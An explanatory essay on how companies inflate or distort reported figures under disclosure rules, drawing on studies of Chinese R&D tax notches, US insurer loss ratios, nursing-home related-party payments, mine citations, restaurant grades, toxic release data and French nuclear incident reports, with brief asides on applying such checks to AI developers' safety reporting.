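China's InnoCom programme cuts the corporate income tax rate to 15 percent for firms that qualify as high-tech. The standard rate was 33 percent for Chinese-owned firms before a 2008 reform and 25 percent for all firms after it. To qualify, a firm has to spend at least a set share of its sales on research and development. The share was 5 percent for all firms before the reform. Afterwards it was 6 percent for small firms, 4 percent for medium-sized firms and 3 percent for large ones. Economists call such a rule a notch because a firm gets the whole reward on reaching a single threshold. A large firm with sales of 1,000 and a taxable profit of 100 pays 25 in tax if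 it reports research spending of 29, but about 15 if it reports 30 and meets the other conditions. Reporting one more unit of research spending therefore saves it about ten units of tax.

Chen and colleagues used tax records for 2008 to 2011, which cover about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year. About 8 percent of the records show any research spending. Unusually many of the firms reporting research reported just enough to qualify, and each size group clustered only at its own threshold. Large foreign-owned firms paid low tax rates before 2008 whether or not they qualified, and they showed no clustering then. After the reform ended those rates, they clustered at 3 percent, so the tax rule is very likely the cause. The researchers estimate that in 2011 the rule raised reported research spending by 25 percent among large firms, 17 percent among medium-sized firms and 10 percent among small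 ones, counting only firms close enough to the threshold to respond.

Some of that increase was reclassification. Chinese accounting rules place research under administrative expenses, together with office salaries, business travel and office equipment. Hiring new researchers should leave a firm's travel and office costs roughly unchanged, while relabeling office costs as research lowers the other administrative expenses it reports. Those other expenses dropped exactly at the thresholds, by 0.8 percent of sales at large firms, 1.3 percent at medium-sized firms and 1.4 percent at small firms. For a large firm, the drop equals about a quarter of the research spending it needed to qualify. Firms in each group showed no such drop at the thresholds that applied to the other groups.

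The drop alone does not prove relabelling. A firm might really have moved money from its offices to its laboratories, or started to count research it used to overlook. Firms also decide for themselves whether to seek the tax cut, so those just above the line may differ from those just below it. Chen and colleagues built a model in which firms can either do more research or relabel, and fitted it to the data. They estimate that relabelling makes up 24.2 percent of reported research spending on average.

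Three quarters of the spending was therefore genuine, and the same model implies that doubling real research would raise a firm's productivity by 9 percent. A spending target can get firms to do more real research. But the 24.2 percent is relabelling's share of all reported research. Its share of the increase the tax cut produced must be larger, because firms in the model relabel only to obtain the tax cut.

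Firms manipulated the part of the ratio that was hardest to check, and did not seem to manipulate the denominator, sales. They could have reached the required share by reporting lower sales, yet sales show no dip at the thresholds. The tax authority could compare sales with customers' invoices, and managers had little wish to understate a number others used to judge their work.

The programme's audits also made relabelling more expensive. Firms have to apply and undergo a special audit, so inspectors can concentrate on a fairly small group. With an ordinary tax credit, which every firm would receive for each unit of research, the same inspectors would have to watch many more firms. For this reason, Chen and colleagues find that a notch can be a cheaper way than a credit to encourage real research where relabelling is easy, though the credit works better where relabelling is hard. In their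 simulations, larger tax cuts and lower thresholds attract firms with stronger motives to relabel.

A safety disclosure would rarely be worth as much to a company as a ten-point tax cut, so the 24.2 percent figure is not a forecast for safety budgets. The method of detection applies more directly. The researchers could see the relabelling only because the tax records listed other administrative expenses alongside research. Detecting reclassification into a safety budget will similarly require yearly figures for the neighbouring categories as well as the safety total.

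Charities do this too, even where no law sets a threshold. Many donors prefer charities that spend little on raising money. In *Expense Misreporting in Nonprofit Organizations* (2006), Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman studied American charities that reported no fundraising costs. They concluded that misreporting explains at least some of the zeros, and that it was less likely where a charity used an outside accountant. A zero can be honest, for instance if volunteers do all the fundraising. It can also result from how a charity divides shared costs. For example, if a charity posts a leaflet that contains both health advice and a request for money, it can count all the printing and postage as public education.

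### Health insurers and the 80 percent floor

The Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, requires insurers that sell to individuals and small employers to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical care, a share known as the medical loss ratio. Insurers that fall short must return the difference to customers. Healthcare Economist's *What was the impact of regulating markups for US health insurance?* (2023) gives the example of an insurer that collects 100 dollars in premiums, spends 75 on care and owes a rebate of 5.

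Besides medical claims, insurers may count what they spend on improving the quality of care. Suppose an insurer collects premiums of 100, pays claims of 78 and spends 1 on quality. Its ratio is 79 percent, one point below the floor. It has several ways to respond, and the last column of this table shows what each leaves for administration and profit:

| Response | Premiums | Claims | Reported quality spending | Ratio | Rebate | Left for administration and profit |
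|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the rebate | 100 | 78 | 1 | 79% | 1 | 20 |
| Cut premiums | 98.75 | 78 | 1 | 80% | 0 | 19.75 |
| Pay more in claims | 100 | 79 | 1 | 80% | 0 | 20 |
| Reclassify 1 of administration as quality | 100 | 78 | 2 | 80% | 0 | 21 |

An insurer profits most by reclassifying its existing spending, which changes nothing for patients. For example, it might count part of its computer department as improving the quality of care, and so meet the required spending minimum with the same staff, doctors and treatments. Cutting premiums, which the law was meant to encourage, is the least profitable response unless the lower price attracts new customers.

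An insurer below the floor must rebate whatever it saves on claims, so it loses much of its reason to bargain with hospitals. In the longer run, higher costs can even help it. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, point out that the rule caps an insurer's margin but not the level of its profit, so a 20 percent margin yields twice as much on premiums of $200 as on premiums of $100.

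Cicala and colleagues used the introduction of the rule as a natural experiment to see which response insurers chose, comparing insurers that had been further below the floor with those nearer to it. Medical claims rose almost one for one with the distance below the floor. They estimated the increase at 7 percent in the individual market and 2 percent in the group market, and found no effect on premiums. According to the American Economic Association, the rise was about as large as the average distance below the floor, roughly 8 percent.

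Here the spending really did rise, but it is still unclear what customers got for it. The extra money may have paid for better coverage, with patients paying less of their own bills, or for higher prices from doctors and hospitals for the same treatment. In *Cost of Service Regulation in U.S. Health Care*, a Cato Institute brief on their study, the researchers allow that higher prices could explain the entire increase. A ratio of spending to premiums cannot separate the two because it counts both the same way.

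An insurer can also raise its ratio by overpaying medical practices owned by the same group. Suppose the insurer in the table pays such practices 1 more than the market price for the same treatments. Claims rise to 79 and the ratio reaches 80 percent. The insurer keeps 20 and the practices gain the extra 1, so the group has 21. That is the same total as if the insurer had reclassified its administration, but here every bill is a real medical bill.

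### Nursing homes and their owners' other companies

Many American nursing homes rent their buildings or buy management services from companies that their own owners control. In *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care*, Gandhi and Olenski (2024) estimated how much profit was hidden in these payments, a practice they call tunneling.

An outsider who sees a high rent can't easily tell whether the building is expensive or the owner is overcharging. The study therefore compared the change in costs at homes that switched to a related company with the change at other homes over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. If the related company charges a fair price, a home's costs should not jump just because its supplier's ownership has changed. The researchers' records came from Illinois, which has required homes to report their dealings with related companies for about two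 decades.

Costs did jump at homes with related suppliers, by about 20 percent for real estate and 25 percent for management, according to a report on the first version of the study in McKnight's, a trade publication. About three quarters of the homes bought from related companies. Gandhi and Olenski applied their estimated markups to all such dealings and calculated that homes hid 68 percent of their profits this way in 2019. At that rate, a home's accounts would show only $32 of every $100 in profit its owner earned. About half of American nursing homes report a loss in any given year, according to Lehigh University, where Olenski teaches. These estimates suggest that many of those losses exist only on paper.

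The 68 percent figure is based on homes that switched to related companies and is extrapolated to homes that had always used them. The first version of the study put it at 63 percent. It is also an average, and some homes hid little or nothing. The evidence comes from one state. Gandhi suspects the practice is even more marked nationally, but this is a guess. A related company might sometimes provide better service than the old supplier, in which case part of the higher cost would be genuine.

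Homes have reasons to report low profits. According to Gandhi and Olenski, low reported profits may persuade regulators to raise payment rates and relax quality standards, and money that has left the home is harder for a patient to recover in a malpractice suit. The practice is not illegal, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Nursing Home Industry Profits Obscured by Related-Party Transactions*. KFF Health News' *Nursing Home Owners Drained Cash During Pandemic While Residents Deteriorated* reports that federal Medicaid experts warned that such dealings "may artificially inflate" the cost of care that homes report to the government.

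A company could use the same payment to look generous. Suppose a nursing home had to publish what it spends on infection control, and bought its cleaning from a sister company. If it doubled the cleaning fee, much of its reported spending on infection control would double, and the companies' common owner would lose nothing. An auditor who traced the money would find balanced books, real invoices and a payment the home had actually made.

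To detect this, a reader needs to know what the service cost the supplier. Consumer Voice's *2023 Related Party Report* (2024) compared nursing homes' payments with the costs reported for their related companies and found some payments nearly 1,200 percent higher. These are extreme cases, chosen by a group that campaigns for nursing-home residents. The group also found that federal cost reports contain too little about related companies for officials to establish whether public money goes to care or to profit. A rule on safety spending could close this gap by counting purchases from related companies at the supplier's own cost, but the supplier would then have to disclose its accounts too.

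## Violations found by inspectors

The main reason to trust inspection findings, or other measures of conduct, more than spending figures is that someone outside the firm produces them. A nursing home can raise its reported spending by paying more to its owner's other companies. However, a firm can still influence some of the steps between a broken rule and a published record.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) describes how mine inspections work in the United States. The federal Mine Act sets safety rules, and inspectors from the Mine Safety and Health Administration must visit each surface mine at least twice a year and each underground mine at least four times. An inspector who finds a violation writes a citation and decides whether the violation is serious, meaning that it contributes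 significantly to a hazard. If the danger is immediate, the inspector issues an imminent danger order, and miners must leave the affected area until the mine has fixed the problem. The agency usually posts the results on its website within a day. The company can contest a citation before an independent commission, which may reduce or dismiss it.

The public often sees a citation before any challenge to it has been resolved. In its annual report for 2014, the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway listed 47 serious citations, one imminent danger order and $219,000 in proposed penalties at its underground Bridger coal mine. Nineteen legal actions over the mine began that year, and 11 were pending at the end of the year.

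The number of citations also depends on how long inspectors look. In the data that Christensen and colleagues used, inspectors issued an average of 0.08 citations per hour at mines whose owners were registered with the SEC, and 0.10 at other mines. At those rates, 500 hours at a registered company's mine would produce 40 citations, and 300 hours at another mine would produce 30. The first mine would look worse by total citations, although inspectors found fewer problems per hour there. Dividing citations by inspection hours corrects most of this distortion, but not all, because inspectors probably find the obvious problems first.

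Inspection hours also don't measure how strict inspectors are. Until July 1997, restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles County could deduct up to 40 points out of 100 for their overall impression of a restaurant. The county then dropped these deductions and kept only fixed ones for particular faults. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reports that scores rose by about 8 points on average. Jin and Leslie presume that the kitchens were no cleaner. That November, a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens and scores fell, presumably because inspectors became harsher.

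### Mine citations in securities filings

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Jay Rockefeller, a senator from the state, responded by adding a disclosure rule to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about financial reform. Section 1503 of the act requires SEC-registered mine owners to include serious citations, proposed penalties, legal actions and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. American companies must also file a notice, called an 8-K, within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order. Unlike the SEC's rule on environmental spending, Section 1503 has no materiality threshold, so owners must report even a single minor penalty.

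The mine agency had published almost all of this information since 2000, but few people visited its website, and the records were hard to connect to a parent company. The Bridger mine, for instance, appeared under the Bridger Coal Company. PacifiCorp owned two thirds of that company, and Berkshire Hathaway's energy business owned PacifiCorp. In the new filings, the parent company added up the citations under its own name and put them in a report that its top managers had to certify.

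Christensen and colleagues measured the effect of this repetition by comparing the change at mines with SEC-registered owners with the change at other mines from 2002 to 2013. The citation data covered 2,726 mines with registered owners and 23,533 others. After the law, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11 percent and injuries per hour worked by about 13 percent at the registered companies' mines, relative to the others. Mines report their own injuries, so the researchers counted only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week, which are harder to hide.

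Output per hour of labour in coal mines also fell by 7.1 percent relative to the comparison group. Assuming a wage of 25 dollars an hour and a coal price of 50 dollars a ton, the researchers calculated that the lost output raised labour costs by about 0.9 percent of revenue. (The paper's abstract gives 0.9 percent as the fall in productivity itself, which is a different quantity.) The slowdown makes the safety gains more believable, because a company that had only argued its inspectors out of citations would have had no reason to dig more slowly.

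Investors seem to have noticed the filings. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41 percent in the two days after an 8-K about an imminent danger order. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, reported a fall of 0.39 percent. After a company's first such notice, the average fall was about 2 percent. Before the law, when these orders appeared only on the agency's website, prices showed no clear reaction over five days. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings more when a company filed a notice than when the order was only on the website. The price evidence is weaker than the evidence on citations and injuries, because only 37 of the 151 companies filed any notices and the average fall was only weakly significant.

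The study's main comparison assumes that the two groups of mines would have followed the same trend without the law. They had followed the same trend in earlier years, including after a 2006 disaster that caused similar public alarm and led Congress to tighten the rules for all mines. This makes it less likely that public anger, which might affect well-known companies more, explains the result. Inspectors might also have become more lenient once serious citations had to appear in financial reports. If they had recorded serious breaches as minor, minor citations should have risen or stayed level, but these also fell, even though companies did not have to disclose them.

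The study can't show whether the safety gains were worth the lost output, or whether the same rule would change companies without shareholders. It measures only the effect of repeating citations to a new audience. Every mine in the comparison had regular inspections throughout, so the results do not show what effect publicity would have without inspectors.

### One employer's fine as a warning to others

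The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, began a similar policy in 2009. Whenever an employer's violations led to a fine of at least $40,000, the agency sent a press release to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*.

The threshold for press releases let researchers separate the effect of publicity from the effect of bad behaviour. A workplace fined $41,000 probably had much the same faults as one fined $39,000, but only the first got a press release. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this threshold to study how other employers responded. The sample contained 150,000 inspections, according to IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*. After a release, other workplaces broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to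 improve compliance as much as one press release did.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers wanted to avoid trouble with their workers, such as costly demands or departures. The effect may therefore be weaker where workers have little bargaining power or there is no local newspaper. The American Economic Association mentions the decline of unions and local news as a concern.

The figure of 210 does not mean that press releases can replace inspections. Every release reported an inspector's findings, and other employers had reason to worry only because an inspector might visit them too. The estimate is also for fines near $40,000, and the comparison would be misleading if employers could negotiate their fines to just below that amount.

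### Violations in the water bill

Drinking water is a less clear example of violations found by inspectors, because American water suppliers do much of the testing against government limits themselves and must report any violations to the state. Since 1999, they have also had to give their customers a yearly report that includes these violations. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers must mail it.

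Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Before the rule, large suppliers averaged about one violation every two years. According to the researchers' own summary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, mailing the reports cut these suppliers' violations by 30 to 44 percent and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

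A later national study supports the basic finding but not the importance of mailing. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, used records from 46,900 suppliers between 1990 and 2001. Suppliers with more than 500 customers had to publish their reports, for instance in a newspaper, while smaller ones only had to provide them on request. The researchers compared matched suppliers above and below this threshold. Publishing reduced health violations by about 0.04 a year per supplier, or 33 percent, from an average of 0.12. The effect lasted for the four years they could observe. Whether mailing had any additional effect depended on the model used. The main result disappeared in one version that left out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers, so large suppliers may account for much of it.

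The reason suppliers responded is unclear. Customers can't easily switch to another supplier, and drinking is a tiny share of the water they use, so lost sales are an unlikely reason. In the Massachusetts study, Bennear and Olmstead thought political pressure was the best explanation. The national study found no consistent difference between richer and poorer areas or between areas with different politics. Baker and colleagues now lean towards thinking that operators learned to run their systems better, though they could not observe this directly.

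The national database is also incomplete. A government audit estimated that states correctly passed on 76 percent of health violations to the federal environmental agency, and only about 16 percent of failures to test or report. If all suppliers' violations went missing equally often, this would mostly add noise to the study. But a comparison of two suppliers in different states could easily mislead, since one may appear to have fewer violations only because its state passes on a smaller share of them.

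### The letter in the restaurant window

Los Angeles County introduced its restaurant grades in January 1998, two months after the television report. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Jin and Leslie found that scores rose by 4.4 points where restaurants had to display the grade card, after allowing for changes in the scoring. Scores had risen about twice as much when the county changed its criteria the year before.

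Customers responded to hygiene grades once restaurants had to display them. Before that, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Afterward, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. For the average restaurant in the study, an A instead of a B was worth about 13,000 dollars a year.

The grades' effect on illness is much less certain. Jin and Leslie reported that the grades reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent, which persuaded many policymakers. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader extended the data in *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* (2017) and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades began. Illness then fell sharply across southern California, including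 in counties that had not changed their grading. In a 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie defended their conclusion but acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles was clear only when compared with central and northern California, and was insignificant when compared with the rest of the south. The 20 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the grades prevented illness. Fung and colleagues had rated the policy highly effective in 2007, before this challenge.

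Grades elsewhere have also been less informative than the theory predicts. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant had an A, so the grade hardly distinguished them. In New York, a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be at later inspections, and Ho found no discernible fall in foodborne illness after the city introduced letter grades in 2010. According to *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?*, New York restaurants did get better inspection scores and lower fines, but if the scores are this inconsistent, it is hard to know how much cleaner the kitchens became.

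The mine study gives a better reason to trust violation records, because serious injuries fell along with citations. When only an inspection score improves, the cause may be safer conduct, more lenient inspectors or both.

### Ways to bend the record

Firms can contest inspectors' findings, which protects them from mistakes but also gives a company with good lawyers a cleaner record than an equally careless one without them. If a regulator publishes only settled findings, firms can also delay publication by contesting everything. Berkshire Hathaway's mine report avoids this by listing citations whether or not the company has contested them, alongside the legal actions. Disputes can also use up inspectors' time. Ho found that New York's system moved inspections away from more serious health hazards to settle disputes about grades.

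Publication can also change the inspector's behaviour. If a Los Angeles inspector has given a restaurant 88 points after deducting 2 for a dirty toilet, ignoring the toilet would raise the score to 90 and the grade to an A. Christensen and colleagues cite Jin and Leslie's finding that scores just above the grade boundaries became more common once inspectors knew the grades would be public. Publishing the score and the individual faults instead of a letter would make a point or two matter less, though customers might find this information harder to use.

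A firm may also comply only when and where someone is checking. Los Angeles County times most of its inspections at random, which makes it harder for restaurants to clean up just for the visit. But an owner who gets a low grade can pay $161 for another inspection, up to once a year. The county introduced this option so that a restaurant would not carry a bad grade for months over a fault it had already fixed. Because the owner expects the second inspection, they can also prepare for the visit that decides the grade.

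Firms that do their own testing can more easily avoid recording violations. Suppose a rule allows bacteria in up to 5 percent of a water supplier's monthly samples. A supplier that finds bacteria in 3 of 50 samples is over the limit at 6 percent. If it then takes 10 more samples and all are clean, it has 3 in 60, which is exactly 5 percent, and is no longer in violation. *Sampling out*, a study of more than 500 Massachusetts suppliers from 1993 to 2003, found that suppliers took extra samples strategically, and that a significant number of additional violations would have appeared if they had kept to the legal requirements.

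### Hazards that no rule covers

A violation record can include only breaches of existing rules. Recorded water violations rose in the early 1990s because two new federal rules took effect, and they could have risen even if water quality had not changed.

This can also steer firms towards hazards that nobody counts. Chlorine kills bacteria but produces by-products that may cause cancer, so a supplier that added more chlorine to reduce bacterial violations could create a different risk. Baker and colleagues found no increase in violations for the regulated by-products, though these violations were too rare to rule one out. Suppliers could also switch to disinfectants that produce other by-products, such as bromate. The government did not regulate those until 2002 and nobody monitored them before then, so customers could have drunk more of them without the supplier recording a violation.

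A clean record is stronger evidence of safety where detailed rules cover the main hazards and inspectors regularly check for breaches. It would mean much less for AI developers, which no government agency routinely inspects.

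## Incidents, injuries and emissions counted by the firm

Most rules on injuries, accidents and pollution make the firm count its own events and report the total, because an inspector visits a mine, for example, only a few times a year, while its workers see what goes wrong every day. This count reflects actual harm more closely than a budget or a citation does, but it can also affect the reputation of the firm that reports it.

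### From a leak to a published number

Imagine that a valve at the factory leaks a toxic chemical for two hours one night. A reader will learn of it only if it gets through every step between the valve and the public record, and something can go wrong at each of them:

- The leak happens. Luck plays a part in this, so a careless factory can have a year without one.
- Someone notices. If the factory has no night shift and no sensor near the valve, nobody will.
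- A manager judges whether the leak meets the legal definition. Suppose the rule covers leaks of more than 100 pounds. If nobody measured the flow, an estimate of 95 pounds keeps the leak off the report.
- Someone writes it up. A supervisor may log the night's work as routine maintenance, or wait until nobody remembers the details.
- The company sends the report. It may send it months late, or describe the leak so vaguely that nobody can classify it.
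- The government publishes it. The agency may add the leak to a state total, so that readers can't tell which factory it came from.

Only some of these reporting failures involve dishonesty, since a factory that never noticed a leak can truthfully report none. They also need different remedies, because a fine for hiding leaks doesn't address leaks that nobody noticed, and a sensor doesn't show whether a manager's estimate was fair.

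### Toxic releases

*Information as Risk Regulation* (Graham, 2001) traces the Toxics Release Inventory, the American system for reporting toxic releases, to a gas leak that killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, in December 1984. Congress passed the reporting law in 1986, and manufacturers submitted their first figures in 1988. The day before they did, Monsanto's chief executive told his managers that the company would cut its toxic air pollution by 90 percent in less than five years.

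A decade after the law passed, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that disclosure had helped to cut releases of the listed chemicals by nearly half. Reported releases continued to fall. Releases to air fell by 57 percent from 2007 to 2019 (EPA 2021) and by 34 percent from 2011 to 2020 (EPA 2022). Total releases, which include waste that firms put on land or in water, fell by 19 percent in the first period and 27 percent in the second. Metal mines have a large effect on these totals, and excluding them changes the 19 percent fall to 37 percent.

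Some of the decline in reported releases may not reflect a decline in pollution. A factory has to report a chemical only if it has at least 10 employees and either makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical a year or otherwise uses 10,000 pounds, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Toxics Release Inventory*, a critique from a group that opposes much regulation. Suppose a factory processes 26,000 pounds of a solvent one year and releases 1,000 pounds, then processes 24,000 pounds the next year and releases 920. Its releases have fallen by 8 percent, but the public data would show a drop from 1,000 pounds to zero because the factory no longer has to report the solvent.

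Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that up to 40 percent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts may have come from factories that no longer had to report. If a reader ignored the reporting thresholds and sorted factories into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, up to 45 percent of the rankings could be wrong. Both figures are upper limits for one state.

Changes in reporting rules can also make pollution appear to rise. The Mercatus Center notes that in January 2001 the EPA cut the reporting threshold for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100. Many small users of lead then had to report for the first time, though they may have released no more than before. The EPA's trend figures avoid part of this problem by including only chemicals that firms had to report in every year of the period.

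Air monitors provide an independent check on the emissions that factories report. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. Factories reported large drops that did not always appear in the monitor readings. Monitors detect chemicals from other sources too, so a mismatch in one place proves little about any one factory.

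Their other test used only the first digit of each figure. In many natural collections of numbers, the first digit is 1 about 30 percent of the time and 9 less than 5 percent of the time, a pattern called Benford's law. The monitors' readings followed a similar declining pattern, so honest emission reports should have too. Reports for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that factories were not estimating these two heavily regulated chemicals accurately. The test can't show which factories were wrong, or whether they reported too much or too little. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, later used the same law and found that reports on lead had become more accurate.

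Errors can also make a factory look far worse than it is. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, found that a Boeing plant in Portland, Oregon, had reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds to air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. Part of such a release may be hexavalent chromium, which causes cancer. Reporters spent months looking for victims, but the figures were wrong. Boeing had started to count all the chromium materials it bought, and had forgotten that most of them ended up on its aircraft or in its filters. In 2016 it had told the state regulator that it released 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium.

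The federal system had little chance of catching this, because few factories measure what leaves their chimneys. Many multiply their production by a standard emission factor, a rough average for the process that may be decades old. EPA staff contact factories that report the largest changes or releases. They had asked Boeing about its figures, and Boeing had answered that the figures were accurate. Oregon requires factories to submit the calculations behind each figure and has its engineers check them.

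ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 factories that seemed to cause the highest cancer risks. Of the 109 that replied, 29 percent found errors in their reports. That share can't be applied to the whole inventory, because the reporters picked factories with unusually high figures and companies have more reason to correct figures that make them look bad. Figures that are mistakenly low probably stay in the data longer.

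It is also uncertain how much of the genuine decline came from disclosure. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of petroleum refineries, found no significant fall in oil companies' share prices around the reporting dates. It concludes that publication most probably worked through state and local governments that used the data, and that the inventory has received credit that belongs to ordinary limits on other pollutants.

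### Injuries missing from the log

Employers have similar discretion over injuries. If a rule counts every work injury that needs more than first aid, a firm must log a cut that a doctor stitches but not a similar one that is only bandaged. A supervisor who wants a month with no recorded injuries can send the worker to the company nurse instead of a hospital. Workers may also keep quiet about injuries to avoid blame or keep their shifts.

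Researchers can estimate how many injuries the firm's log leaves out by comparing it with a second list, such as compensation claims to an insurer. The method is called capture–recapture, and biologists use it to count wild animals. Suppose the log has 60 injuries, the insurer's list has 50, and 40 are on both. The log contains 80 percent of the injuries on the insurer's list. If it contains the same share of all injuries, the true total is 60 ÷ 0.8, or 75, and the log is missing 15.

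This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an injury more likely to be on the other. In practice, a broken leg will probably appear in both the log and the insurer's records, while a strained back may appear in neither. The overlap then makes the log look more complete than it is, and the true total is higher than 75. Because serious injuries are harder to leave out, Christensen and colleagues counted only those in their study of mine citations.

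### More reports from French nuclear plants

A rise in reported incidents can mean that a firm has become more open as well as that its safety has worsened. Some of the best evidence on this comes from France, where the managers of nuclear plants must declare every "significant safety event" they detect to the national safety authority. These events are departures from operating rules, and most are minor. A manager may prefer not to declare one, because a declaration can lead to expensive repairs or count against the manager's own record. But hiding one is also risky. In 2014, Greenpeace activists invaded the Fessenheim plant after it emerged that managers had understated an incident.

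Since 2006, French law has also required each plant to have a local commission of elected officials, environmental groups, union members and experts. The commission receives a list of the plant's events and can question the plant's managers, publish newsletters or hire independent scientists. Some commissions have about 4,000 euros a year, barely enough for two meetings, while others have nearly 200,000.

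Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, used 234 yearly records from 50 reactors between 2008 and 2015 to study whether better-funded commissions changed what managers did. Reactors declared an average of 13.5 events a year where the commission had less than 50,000 euros, and 10.6 where it had more than 100,000. The larger budgets may have reduced incidents, or low reporting may have led to the larger budgets, since a commission that suspects a plant of underreporting may ask for more money.

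To get around this, Bizet and colleagues used errors in local government budgets. The French departments, which help fund the commissions, forecast their revenue each year and often get it wrong. These errors affect a commission's funding two years later, but presumably have nothing to do with how well anyone runs a reactor. Comparing only the funding differences that came from these errors, the researchers found that more money led to more declared events. An extra 1,000 or 2,000 euros, depending on the model, increased the number of declared events by 1 percent.

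The rise in reports could still have meant that the plants had become less safe. The researchers therefore looked at automatic reactor shutdowns, which managers cannot hide because the reactor stops supplying electricity. Neither the number of shutdowns nor the share of production lost to unplanned maintenance and stoppages changed significantly. If safety stayed about the same while reports rose, managers were probably reporting events that they would otherwise have concealed. They may also have been looking harder for events, and it is not possible to tell this apart from greater honesty using the data.

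The incentive can be written as a formula. Let α be what it costs a manager to report one event, q the chance of an audit, and β the penalty for each event that an audit finds beyond those reported. If an audit is equally likely to reveal any share of the events, the manager does best to report a share s of them:

s = 1 − α / (qβ)

This holds as long as the manager has detected that many events and hiding one costs more on average than reporting it. Suppose reporting costs 2, the chance of an audit is one half and the penalty is 10. Then s is 1 − 2/5, or 60 percent, and a plant with 20 events declares 12. If the penalty doubles, s rises to 80 percent and the plant declares 16. Stronger penalties also give the manager a reason to prevent events, but the declared count will still rise unless the true number falls to 15 or fewer.

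The French result is not very firm. The increase in reports was only weakly significant when the model compared each reactor only with its own record in other years. Emergency uses of safeguard systems, which are also hard to hide, fell as budgets rose. Bizet and colleagues call this effect small, but it amounts to about 0.03 fewer uses per reactor for each extra 1,000 euros, when the average is only 0.2 a year, so safety may really have improved somewhat. *Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring*, Bizet's early abstract of the project, had even reported that plants declared fewer incidents when commissions had more money. Bizet, Bonev and Leveque later extended the records back to 1978, and the abstract of their paper *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* again reports a significant rise in compliance and little or no direct effect on safety.

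A reader of any incident report can use the same approach, which is to look for events that the firm could not have hidden and see whether they rose as well. In this invented example, a company's total rises by about the same amount in both cases:

| | Last year | This year, with better reporting | This year, with worse safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor events declared | 40 | 60 | 58 |
| Automatic shutdowns | 10 | 10 | 15 |
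| Production lost to unplanned stops | 2% | 2% | 3% |

A jump in minor events is easier to interpret if the reader knows what else changed, since new sensors, a new hotline or a wider definition could explain it. A single French reactor averages less than one automatic shutdown a year, so a reader would need to pool several reactors or several years for a meaningful comparison.

Sometimes a higher count means weaker safety. In *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen found more safety incidents at American nuclear plants that were farther from the regulator's regional office. Staff at those plants also had less training for emergencies. Better reporting at the distant plants is unlikely to explain the difference, because resident inspectors monitor every plant daily.

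### Healthier patients for heart surgeons

A firm can also make an accurate count look better by choosing which cases it takes. In December 1990, New York began publishing how many patients died after heart bypass surgery at each hospital. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both kinds that November. The states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who has examined a patient knows more about that patient's condition than the state's data show.

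Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, each with a 1 percent risk of dying, and 20 sick ones, each with a 10 percent risk. On average, 2.8 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away half of the sick patients, an average of 1.8 of the remaining 90 will die, and the death rate falls from 2.8 to 2 percent with no gain in skill. Unless the rate is perfectly adjusted for patients' risk, the surgeon still gets some reward for turning sick patients away.

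In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues tested for this using the records of older Americans on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, from 1987 to 1994. They compared bypass patients, whom surgeons can turn away, with heart attack patients, whom hospitals generally have to admit. They measured illness by how much hospital care a patient had needed in the year before.

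After the reports began, bypass patients in the two states became healthier by 3.7 to 5.3 percent relative to patients elsewhere, but heart attack patients did not. More people had bypass surgery, but all of the increase was among healthier patients. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points. The evidence on whether more of these patients died is mixed.

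Earlier studies looked only at patients who had bypass surgery and concluded that the reports saved lives. Dranove and colleagues reproduced that result, finding that deaths within a year of surgery fell by about one percentage point, but they attributed this to surgeons operating on healthier people. In a survey they cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

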